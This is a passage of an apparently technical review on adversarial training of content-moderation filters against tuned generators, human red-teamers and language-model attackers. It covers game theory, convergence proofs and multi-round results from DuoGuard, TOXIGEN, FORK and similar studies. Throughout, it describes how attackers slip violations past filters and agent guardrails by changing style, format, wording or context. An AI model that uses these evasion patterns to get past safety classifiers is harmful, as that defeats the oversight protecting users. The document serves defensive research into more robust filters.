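The cycle can also occur when the equilibrium involves no randomness. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier and an adversary who can shift each feature by a limited amount. A feature is unreliable if the adversary can shift it by more than the average difference it normally shows. Suppose violations mention "hypothetically" slightly more often than harmless texts do, and the generator can add or drop the word at will. If the filter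 treats the word as suspicious, the generator drops it from violations. The word then becomes a sign of harmless text, the next filter treats it that way, and the generator puts it back.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on such a feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. With enough unreliable features and strong enough regularisation, training never converges, even though the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier ignores all of those features. Balcan and colleagues reach this equilibrium by calculating the adversary's best response to every possible classifier and minimising the resulting loss directly. This works for a linear model, but nobody can write down a language model's best response to a filter.

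### Averaging over past rounds

One way to damp the cycle is for each side to respond to the average of the other's past moves, which game theorists call *fictitious play*. In moderation, the developer would train the filter on texts from all rounds and tune the generator against all past filters.

Suppose both sides of the two-style game start with stories, move at the same time and break ties in favor of stories. The generator then writes stories for 1 round, code for 5, stories for 9 and code for 13. The newest filter also keeps switching, at longer and longer intervals. Only the averages approach the equilibrium, and the generator's overall share of stories takes about 190 rounds to settle within five percentage points of a half. One round of the adversarial loop that Deng and colleagues ran takes about 74 hours of computing, so 190 rounds would take more than a year and a half.

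A developer who deploys only the newest filter gets little of the benefit, because the average over all past filters converges but the newest filter doesn't. Deploying a random choice among all past filters would come closer to the equilibrium.

Convergence can be much slower in larger games. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) measures progress by the *duality gap*, the total that the two sides could still gain by changing their average strategies. One type of game, covered in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), has $n$ styles, of which the filter can learn one. If each side breaks ties by a fixed rule, the gap in this game shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. At that rate, halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds. If ties can fall in the worst possible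 way, the rate can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$, and with ten styles, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

Abernethy and colleagues also prove that, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, some game converges at a rate of only $t^{-1/k}$, even though neither side faces a tie after the first move. They built these games for the proof, so a moderation loop may not resemble them. But there is no general guarantee that training on everything so far will converge quickly.

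The guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum three-by-three game in 1964 in which fictitious play never converges. Extra reward terms, such as one for well-written text, make a real loop less like a zero-sum game. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) deliberately frames the contest between an attacking and a defending model as non-zero-sum.

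Developers already use a rough form of averaging. *CoER* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's data, trains each side against a mixture of current and frozen earlier opponents, partly so that the defender retains what it has learned. Results can look stable while both sides keep changing. In *FORK* (2026), the attacker's average success rate levelled off after the early rounds, but new attackers still made gains against the current guardrail.

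### How a KL penalty damps the cycle

A KL penalty keeps the generator from moving all its violations into one style. Suppose the reference model uses both styles equally often and the reward is 1 for every violation that passes. At $\beta=1$, ideal tuning puts 73% of violations in the style that the filter hasn't learned. The filter catches the other 27%, whereas without the penalty it would catch none. But the next filter switches to catching the more common style, so the cycle continues.

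A penalty can stop the cycle if the filter also responds gradually. Suppose the filter scores each violation by how common its style was among the violations in the training data. If 70% were stories, it scores stories at 0.7 and code at 0.3. The generator's reward is one minus the score. The table shows the share of the generator's violations that are stories, starting from a filter trained only on stories:

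| Round | $\beta=1/3$, newest data only | $\beta=1$, newest data only | $\beta=1/3$, all data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| 2 | 94% | 61% | 46% |
| 3 | 7% | 44% | 49% |
| 4 | 93% | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 7% | 49% | 50% |

Near the 50% mark, raising the score for stories by one point lowers their share in the next round by $1/(2\beta)$ points. With $\beta=1$, each swing is half as large as the one before. With $\beta=1/3$, small swings grow by half each round until the share of stories alternates between 7% and 93%, and the average violation scores only 0.13. Pooling the data prevents this alternation even with the weaker penalty, and the average score rises to 0.5.

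The penalty also has to pull towards a fixed reference model. If the developer continues from the previous generator and penalises distance from that, past rewards accumulate, as described earlier. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) analyse zero-sum games in which both sides learn from accumulated rewards this way. They prove that in games like the two-style one, the strategies keep circling the equilibrium and return arbitrarily close to where they started. The strategies' averages over time still converge.

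With a fixed reference, the newest strategies can converge too. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) proves this for a zero-sum game in which both sides have a KL penalty towards a reference strategy. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) guarantees faster convergence with a similar penalty, as long as both sides learn in small enough steps. Neither result directly covers a loop in which only the generator has a penalty and the developer fully retrains the filter each round.

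### What the DuoGuard theorem guarantees

Deng and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for such a loop, which they used to train a filter named DuoGuard. Let $c$ be the label of a seed text, harmful or harmless, and let $y$ be the generator's rewrite of it. The game is

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{G}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,[-\log p_f(c\mid y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_f(c\mid y)$ is the probability that the filter gives to the seed's label. By the reweighting formula for ideal tuning, the generator's best response is

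$$G(y)\;\propto\;G_{\text{ref}}(y)\;p_f(c\mid y)^{-1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$, a rewrite whose correct label gets a probability of 0.1 gains nine times as much weight as one whose correct label gets 0.9. The filter's best response is to give each rewrite a probability of "harmful" equal to the share of that rewrite's appearances that came from harmful seeds.

An equilibrium exists because the filter's loss is convex in its probabilities and the generator's objective is concave in its distribution. To prove convergence, Deng and colleagues limit how far each best response can move when the other side changes, much as Perdomo and colleagues did for retraining. If the product of the two limits is below 1, the loop approaches the equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion each round. The condition is

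$$\frac{4}{\delta\,\beta\,\alpha\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}}<1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that the filter may give to either label, $\alpha$ is the lowest overall probability of any possible rewrite, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the constant that makes the generator's probabilities add up to 1.

Deng and colleagues note that the condition holds if $\beta$ is large enough, but don't say how large. With $N$ possible rewrites, $\alpha$ is at most $1/N$. Since the filter can't give any label a probability above $1-\gamma$, $\delta$ is at most $(1-\gamma)^{-1/\beta}$, and it follows that $\delta\gamma^{1/\beta}$ is at most 1. The condition therefore requires

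$$\beta>\frac{4N}{\gamma}$$

With 1,000 possible rewrites and $\gamma=0.01$, the theorem requires $\beta$ to exceed 400,000. Tuning could then change the relative probability of two rewrites by only about 0.001%, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when the generator hardly changes. The experiment used $\beta=0.01$.

The loop might still converge when the condition fails, but a very small example suggests that 0.01 is too low for exact best responses. Suppose there are only two possible rewrites, and harmful and harmless seeds are equally common. The reference model turns 80% of harmful seeds into the first text and 80% of harmless seeds into the second. If $L_t$ is the logarithm of the odds that a harmful seed becomes the first text in round $t$, then

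$$L_{t+1}=\log 4-\frac{L_t}{\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $-1/\beta$, so the loop converges only if $\beta$ is above 1. At $\beta=0.01$, the distance grows a hundredfold each round until the limit on the filter's probabilities stops it.

The theorem makes other assumptions that real training doesn't meet:

- Both sides find their exact best response every round.
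- The filter can give any text any probability, regardless of the scores it gives to similar texts.
- Every possible rewrite keeps appearing in the data.
- A rewrite always has the same label as its seed.

Under the last assumption, the same text in the small example is harmful when it comes from a harmful seed and harmless when it comes from a harmless one. But under a written policy, the label should depend on the text itself. With correct labels, an unrestricted filter could end the contest in one round, as shown earlier for independent labels. In practice, the contest continues because filters have limited capacity, many texts never appear, and some labels are wrong. The theorem assumes that none of these problems exist.

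### DuoGuard's results

The practical method is less strict than the theorem. For each seed, an uncensored 8-billion-parameter model writes eight new prompts in the target language. The model is told to take inspiration from the seed rather than translate it, and to write text that is "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation". These instructions make it more likely that the seed's label no longer fits the new prompts.

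To check that each rewrite still matches its seed's label, the untuned version of the generator rates the rewrite's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The developers keep rewrites of harmless seeds rated 2 or lower and rewrites of harmful seeds rated 3 or higher. They also discard refusals and rewrites whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters. Rewrites that pass the rating check and that the filter misclassifies become the preferred examples for tuning the generator, as in Yu and colleagues' loop. Because of the rating check, subtle violations that both the filter and the rater miss never reach the training set.

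Misclassified rewrites stay in the training set, so retraining is closer to averaging over past rounds than to the best response in the theorem. It may therefore be more stable.

These are the F1 scores in English for the half-billion-parameter DuoGuard and two versions of Llama Guard 3:

| Test set | DuoGuard 0.5B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 43.4 | 88.4 |
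| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 36.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 22.3 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 62.3 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 45.2 | 63.4 |

This is impressive for such a small filter, though its lead varies by test. DuoGuard does worse than the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on XSafety and worse than the 8-billion-parameter version on XSTest and OpenAI's test set. Without RTP-LX, its average lead over the larger model falls from 11.5 points to 5.2. Its seed data also included the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which gave it an advantage on those two tests.

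DuoGuard has had mixed results in outside tests. *CREST* (2025), a paper on a competing multilingual filter, reports an average F1 of 70.3 for DuoGuard on six English test sets and one that mixes languages, with scores ranging from 53 to 87. On the newer multilingual benchmark in *BabelSafe* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter version caught at most 35% of unsafe texts in each of the three groups of results. But that benchmark is unusually hard, and OpenAI's moderation model caught almost nothing on it.

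None of these results show whether the loop converges. Deng and colleagues report only two rounds after the initial filter. They hadn't yet tuned the generator that produced the first round's rewrites, so only the second round could show any benefit from tuning against the filter.

The mix of languages also changed. English made up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the rewrites added in the first round, while German rose from under 5% to 35%. Most of the improvement was in languages other than English. In a separate test without rewrites, adding French seed data to English data raised F1 on the French version of OpenAI's test set from 51.3 to 65.2. More multilingual data, rather than the game, could therefore explain much of the gain. A fair comparison would train another filter on the same number of misclassified rewrites, in the same languages, from a generator that is never tuned.

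To test for convergence, the developers would need to run more rounds and score the same texts with each successive filter. They would also need to tune a new generator against the last filter to see whether it could still find as many mistakes.

### Where the filter has no data

*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) shows how an opponent can exploit the arbitrary scores a classifier gives to examples missing from its training data. The researchers studied generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a classifier tries to tell it from real data. They used simple clusters of points as data, so they could plot what the classifier accepted.

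The classifier's best response was to accept narrow beams that passed through the real data and continued into empty space, where no training point showed that accepting was a mistake. The generator only had to move its points there, and the next classifier needed another complicated shape to exclude them. Oliehoek and colleagues note that this cycle can go on for a long time.

A moderation filter can have the same weakness. If all the violations in its training data are plain English prose, it can classify every training example correctly and still pass the same content written as a poem, a play or a table. If the generator moves to poems, the next filter may learn to block harmful poems but still pass plays. Unlike in the cycle between two styles, the generator can keep moving to new formats without returning to an old one, so keeping old data doesn't prevent this.

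In each round, Oliehoek and colleagues drew random background samples from a box around all the real and artificial data and labelled them as artificial. Convergence was much faster when they used as many background samples as generated points.

A moderation developer would have to adapt this method. Suitable background samples would come from the reference model, other language models and prompts that ask for unusual formats, with each text labelled independently. Random strings of characters would be useless because they don't resemble anything a generator writes, and labelling all unfamiliar text as a violation would teach the filter to block harmless but unusual text, such as poems. DuoGuard's seed data partly serve as background samples, since they come from many sources and stay in the training set every round.

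Oliehoek and colleagues also kept every network that proved useful and calculated the best mixture of them, adding a new network only if it could beat the current mixture. To test the result, they trained fresh opponents against it and measured how much those opponents could gain. Larger opponents gained almost nothing against the mixtures, while even small ones could exploit an ordinary pair of networks. A filter developer can run a similar test by tuning several new generators against a frozen filter and using independent labels to check how many violations pass. The tuning budget has to be the same for every filter compared, since a weak attack can make a filter look robust.

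### Which side updates faster

The result also depends on how quickly each side adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that the slower side becomes the *leader*, because the faster side has time to respond fully to each of the slower side's moves. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails to get past it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and their emails have to get past the retrained filter.

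In a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first. If each side in the two-style game must commit to a single style, the side that moves second always wins, so the filter catches every violation when it moves second and none when it moves first. If the first mover can choose its style at random, half the violations pass whichever side moves first.

When the game isn't zero-sum, both sides can be better off if the people facing the classifier lead. Zrnic and colleagues give an example with linear regression. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from one feature with a true effect of 1, and people can raise that feature by up to 2 to get a higher prediction. If the model leads, everyone raises it by 2. The model's loss, excluding unavoidable noise, is 0.40, and people gain 0.40 in their predictions. If the people lead, they raise the feature by only 1, because a larger change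 would make the retrained model rely on it less. The model's loss falls to 0.25, and people gain 0.50.

A deployed moderation filter usually stays fixed between updates, so attackers can try many prompts against it. Adversarial training meant to prepare the filter for them should therefore give the generator plenty of time to train against each version. DuoGuard's generator trained for one pass through its preference data per round, so its attacks may be weaker than a patient person's.

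A filter that updates slowly can still be a poor leader if the developer retrains it on the latest attacks, because it learns what the generator did last time, not how the generator will respond next. Zrnic and colleagues' leader instead deploys slightly altered versions of its model, waits for the other side to adapt, and moves towards the alterations that led to a lower loss. Their guaranteed limit on the average shortfall grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and halving it takes 16 times as many deployments. That makes the method impractical for training a filter with half a billion parameters, but it could work for choosing a few thresholds.

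A developer who can retrain within hours has the advantages of reacting to the other side's moves, but the other side may learn to exploit those reactions. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to make drivers look scarce, then returned once the pricing algorithm had raised fares.

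## What happened over successive rounds in experiments

Since at least 2019, researchers have retrained filters on text written to fool them. In most of these experiments, people wrote that text. Unlike a tuned generator, they know whether what they wrote breaks the rules, so the labels don't depend on the old filter. They also have no KL penalty, and they write violations on purpose, so the training data never run short of them. The performance results from studies before 2025 are out of date because their filters were small models such as BERT and RoBERTa, but their round-by-round measurements are still useful.

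### Writing against a classifier, word by word

Among the older experiments, the closest to a tuned generator used a language model as the adversary. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, had GPT-3 write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, half of them meant to be toxic and half harmless. Nearly all avoid slurs and swearwords. For about 14,000 of them, a hate-speech classifier called HateBERT influenced each word that GPT-3 chose. The method favours continuations with a high value of

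$$\lambda_L\log p_{\text{GPT-3}}(\text{next word})+\lambda_C\log p_{\text{HateBERT}}(\text{wrong label}\mid\text{text so far})$$

with both weights set to 0.5. After a toxic prompt the wrong label is "harmless", and after a harmless prompt it is "toxic". This resembles the reweighting formula for ideal tuning, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward. But it acts only while GPT-3 is writing, and GPT-3's weights stay the same.

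For 125 prompts, Hartvigsen and colleagues generated one statement with this guidance and one without. The guided statements fooled HateBERT 26% of the time and the ordinary ones 17%. Some guided statements seem to have passed because they were harmless. People judged only 40% of the guided statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 68% of the ordinary ones. A larger check of 8,960 statements, without matched prompts, found the opposite (67% for guided statements and 58% for ordinary ones), so it's unclear whether guidance made the text milder. But guidance did make toxicity harder for the classifier to detect. Among statements that people judged toxic, HateBERT missed 59% of the guided ones and 27% of the ordinary ones.

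They then fine-tuned HateBERT and a classifier based on RoBERTa on equal numbers of guided and ordinary statements, and on both sets together. These are the AUROCs on three sets of human-written text:

| Classifier and test set | Before | Guided | Ordinary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| HateBERT, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
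| HateBERT, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, SocialBiasFrames | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Training on either guided or ordinary statements raises the average AUROC over the six rows from 0.56 to 0.61. Using both sets raises it to 0.66, though that training set was twice as large. So on human-written text there is no sign that attacking the classifier produced better training data than plain generation. HateBERT, the target of the attack, did slightly better after training on ordinary statements than on guided ones. Wrong labels may have affected the comparison, because statements were labeled according to their prompts. In the larger check, a third of the guided statements and two-fifths of the ordinary ones from toxic prompts weren't clearly toxic.

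The results were different on machine-written text. HateBERT's AUROC on guided statements was 0.44 before fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning on guided statements raised it to 1.00, while fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised it only to 0.80. One round of retraining therefore fixed a known weakness almost completely. Hartvigsen and colleagues didn't run the guided method against the retrained classifier, so their results don't show whether it would have found another weakness.

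### Three rounds against crowdworkers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) attacked a filter again after retraining it. They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that would pass a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Workers played for five points, with two tries at each. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the filter on all the messages collected so far plus the Wikipedia comments. From round 2 on, a message had to pass both the original filter and the newest one.

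| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages that passed the original filter | Messages that passed the newest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 76% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 83% | 19% |

Workers got somewhat better at fooling the original filter, so their falling scores against the retrained one reflect a better filter, not tired or lazy attackers. By round 3, only 1.2% of their messages contained profanity, compared with 18% of the offensive messages that other workers wrote with no filter to beat. The word "not" appeared more than three times as often in the round 3 messages as in those written with no filter.

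Retraining worked less well with each round. After retraining, the filter caught 70% of held-out offensive messages from round 1, 57% from round 2 and 50% from round 3, though each round had only 100 offensive test messages. Still, the adversarial data were far more useful than ordinary data. A filter trained on 3,000 offensive messages written without trying to beat a filter caught 8% of the round 3 messages.

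Retraining also made the filter flag ordinary text more often. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86% over the three rounds, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, which means about two and a half times as many false alarms.

Dinan and colleagues then let workers reply to a snippet of conversation instead of writing a message on its own. A remark that reading menus doesn't count is harmless in isolation, but it's an insult to someone who has just said they love to read. Although the researchers had by then retrained the filter on the round 3 messages too, the average score went back up to 2.89. (The share of messages that passed rose to 78%, which should have produced a score well above 4, so one of the two figures may be wrong.)

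### Four rounds of hate speech

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) ran a larger version with 20 trained annotators, a RoBERTa filter and about 10,000 entries per round. Annotators wrote both hateful and harmless entries and tried to make the filter misclassify them. The filter misclassified 54.7% of entries in round 1, then 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three rounds.

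The task changed every round, although the results look like a curve levelling off. Annotators wrote freely in round 1. In round 2 they worked from a list of known weaknesses, such as misspellings and rhetorical questions. In round 3 they took inspiration from real hateful posts, and in round 4 each of them also had a particular target group to write about. From round 2 on, half the entries were small edits of existing entries, meant to reverse the correct label. Annotators made these edits without seeing the filter's output, which may explain some of the drop after round 1.

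The scores on fixed test sets are easier to interpret. Each row below shows the filter that annotators faced in that round, trained on all earlier data. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

| Filter | Round 1 test set | Round 2 test set | Round 3 test set | Round 4 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faced in round 1 | 44.84 | 54.42 | 66.07 | 60.91 |
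| Faced in round 2 | 90.17 | 66.05 | 62.89 | 60.87 |
| Faced in round 3 | 91.37 | 77.14 | 76.97 | 74.83 |
| Faced in round 4 | 92.01 | 78.02 | 75.89 | 75.97 |

Training on the round 1 entries doubled the filter's score on round 1, but the retrained filter did worse than the original on round 3 and no better on round 4. It had apparently become too likely to label entries hateful. On HateCheck, a separate suite of tests for hate-speech filters, it recognised 91% of hateful entries but only 67% of harmless ones, fewer than before. Adding the round 2 entries raised the score on round 4 substantially, from 60.87 to 74.83, and adding round 3 raised it by about one more point.

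Vidgen and colleagues also trained filters without giving extra weight to any round. Adding the round 1 entries to the training data raised the score on the round 1 test set from 45 to 89. Adding each later round's entries changed the score on that round's own test set much less. It rose from 66 to 75 for round 2, stayed at 75 for round 3, and fell from 74 to 73 for round 4. The filter still made many mistakes on the later rounds, but more examples of the same kind no longer reduced them.

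Inconsistent labels may be part of the reason. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect), fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 and 0.52 in the last two rounds. If people disagree about what counts as hateful, the filter can't reach a perfect score. The model may also have been too small to learn the distinctions.

It's also not clear how much the repetition helped. A filter trained on the round 2 entries alone scored 77.43 on round 3 and 74.88 on round 4, about as well as the filter that annotators faced in round 4. But it scored only 80.73 on round 1, whose older entries it hadn't been trained on.

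Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first filter to 95% for the fourth. However, Vidgen and colleagues point out that the list of weaknesses that guided round 2 covers many of the same ones as HateCheck, so this test wasn't fully independent.

### Mixing ways of finding mistakes

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, changed the task between rounds on purpose. They collected 10,996 German examples called GAHD, and helped annotators in a different way each time:

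- In round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the filter.
- In round 2, they checked machine translations of English entries from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset that the filter had misclassified.
- In round 3, they checked sentences from German newspapers that the filter had flagged as hateful.
- In round 4, they edited difficult earlier examples so that the correct label changed.

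The newspaper round is an easy way to find false alarms. The filter flagged 8,056 of a million sentences. Annotators checked 3,227 of them, starting with those flagged with the highest confidence, and only 48 were hateful.

Over the four rounds, macro F1 on held-out GAHD examples rose from 0.623 to 0.822, with larger gains in the early rounds. It fell slightly on ordinary web data. To compare the methods fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues also added just 800 examples from each round to the original training data. Accuracy on the German version of HateCheck, 76.8% to begin with, changed as follows:

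| Examples added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 800 from round 1 | +2.8 |
| 800 from round 2 | +1.2 |
| 800 from round 3 | −2.1 |
| 800 from round 4 | +1.3 |
| 800 from all four rounds mixed | +9.8 |
| All 7,701 training examples | +12.2 |

A mixture of 800 examples gave four-fifths of the benefit of the whole training set. The balance of labels partly explains this. Round 2 was 74% hateful, and training on it cut accuracy on neutral statements about minorities from 36% to 4%. Round 3 was almost entirely harmless, and training on it raised accuracy on the neutral statements to 81% but cut accuracy on veiled insults from 75% to 44%. The mixture scored 91% on the neutral statements and 78% on the insults. But balance can't explain everything, because round 1 was 46% hateful and helped much less than the mixture. Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, which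 is a problem for a developer whose only source of new text is one tuned generator with increasingly uniform output.

### Twenty rounds on another task

The longest of these experiments studied textual inference rather than moderation. In textual inference, a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) used ten passages and collected 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. One group of crowdworkers tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round, a second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements with no model to fool.

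Workers fooled the updated model less and less often, but they kept fooling the unchanged model about as often as before. As in Dinan and colleagues' experiment, retraining caused the decline.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the same starting model on each group's statements and tested it on about 1,000 statements written mostly by experts. Training on statements written without an opponent worked best through the first four rounds. By round 20, training on statements written against the updated model worked best, producing 26% fewer errors than training on those written without an opponent, though each statement cost about twice as much.

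The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was beginning to level off. The best model had reached 84.4% on the expert test, well below the 93.2% that people scored. A newer model trained on the same data did only slightly better, at 85.8%. The workers facing the updated model were still changing how they wrote. Of the three groups, only theirs wrote sentences that became more complex in structure over the rounds.

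The improvement also did not carry over to two outside test sets, where models trained on any of the three groups' statements did about as well as the starting model. Twenty rounds had given the model roughly 700 examples for each of ten passages, far denser coverage than any moderation filter could get across everything users discuss.

### Language models on both sides

Recent systems automate the attacker, and most report a similar early jump. In *AEGIS* (2025), which alternately improves an attacker's and a detector's prompts, the detector caught 8% of malicious articles at the start, 75% after two iterations and 84% after eight. *EvoDefense* (2026) reports that for most models the largest gain came between rounds one and two, and that results levelled off or fluctuated slightly after two to five rounds. The guardrail in *RvB* (2026) improved more steadily, from stopping none of the new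 attacks to 45% of them over four rounds, without getting worse at stopping the old ones. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that a guard trained against an evolving attacker caught 95.0% of unsafe texts across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for one trained on a fixed set of attacks, though newly evolved attacks still exposed weaknesses.

*FORK* has the most informative curves, because its developers tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. Unlike in a moderation loop, the guardrail screens an AI agent's actions and replies, and both sides improve by revising written rules while their weights stay fixed. Its developers alternated four attacker updates with four guardrail updates.

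Averaged over all attackers, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the initial guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. The last two updates did not lower the rate further, and it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The developers chose to use the guardrail from the second update.

The attacker's later updates still raised its success against the current guardrail, from 35.9% to 37.5% in the second update, 31.2% to 35.9% in the third, and 37.5% to 39.1% in the fourth. The guardrail's third update didn't help against the attacker it was responding to, whose success rose from 35.9% to 37.5%. All these differences are small, as each of the 65 pairs of tasks in the test is worth about 1.5 percentage points. The same pairs were also used in training, and the developers ran the whole process only once.

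### Why a flat curve isn't an equilibrium

This is how often attackers fooled the newest filter in the four experiments with comparable figures. A dash means there is no such figure.

| Experiment | Attackers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Crowdworkers | 74% | 32% | 19% | – |
| Vidgen and colleagues | Trained annotators | 55% | 34% | 28% | 28% |
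| Goldzycher and colleagues, newly written entries | Trained annotators | 41% | 35% | – | 31% |
| *FORK*, after each attacker update | Language model | – | 38% | 36% | 39% |

The levels aren't comparable between rows because the tasks and the number of tries differ, so the changes from round to round are more informative. Where there is a figure for round 1, the largest drop comes straight after that round, as expected when the original filter has never seen text written to fool it. Wolf and colleagues' simulated reward models also improved little after three rounds. DuoGuard's two rounds are too few to show a curve. The levelling off is therefore good evidence of diminishing returns, at least when the kind of attacker, the kind of filter and the amount of effort stay the same.

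An equilibrium is a much stronger claim, and a flat success rate can't establish it. In the earlier story-and-code cycle, the attacker's success rate is 100% after each round of tuning, even though both sides keep switching styles. *FORK*'s results contain a faint hint of such cycling. The attacker from the third update was the strongest against the first three guardrails, but other attackers were stronger against the last two. With so few task pairs, this could easily be chance.

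A curve can also flatten because the attackers have run out of things they are allowed to try. Dinan and colleagues' workers did badly until they could use the context of a conversation, and then did better even against a filter trained for one more round. Attackers may also have too little time. Some get only two tries per point or one update per round, whereas reinforcement learning can try tens of thousands of outputs against a fixed filter.

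Sometimes the filter stops improving. By round 3, Vidgen and colleagues' filter no longer gained from new examples, and annotators were still fooling it with more than a quarter of their entries. Noisy labels or a small model could keep the error rate there indefinitely, even if attackers had plenty of room to improve. Three or four rounds is also far fewer than the roughly 190 that fictitious play needed to settle in the story-and-code game.

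A further difficulty is that a tuned generator doesn't write violations on request. Dinan and colleagues obtained 1,000 missed violations per round by asking for them. At the 0.5% rate in the earlier worked example, a developer sampling at random would need to label about 200,000 texts to find as many. With a normal labelling budget, each round would add only a handful of new violations, and the filter could learn so little from them that its error rate would look flat from the start.
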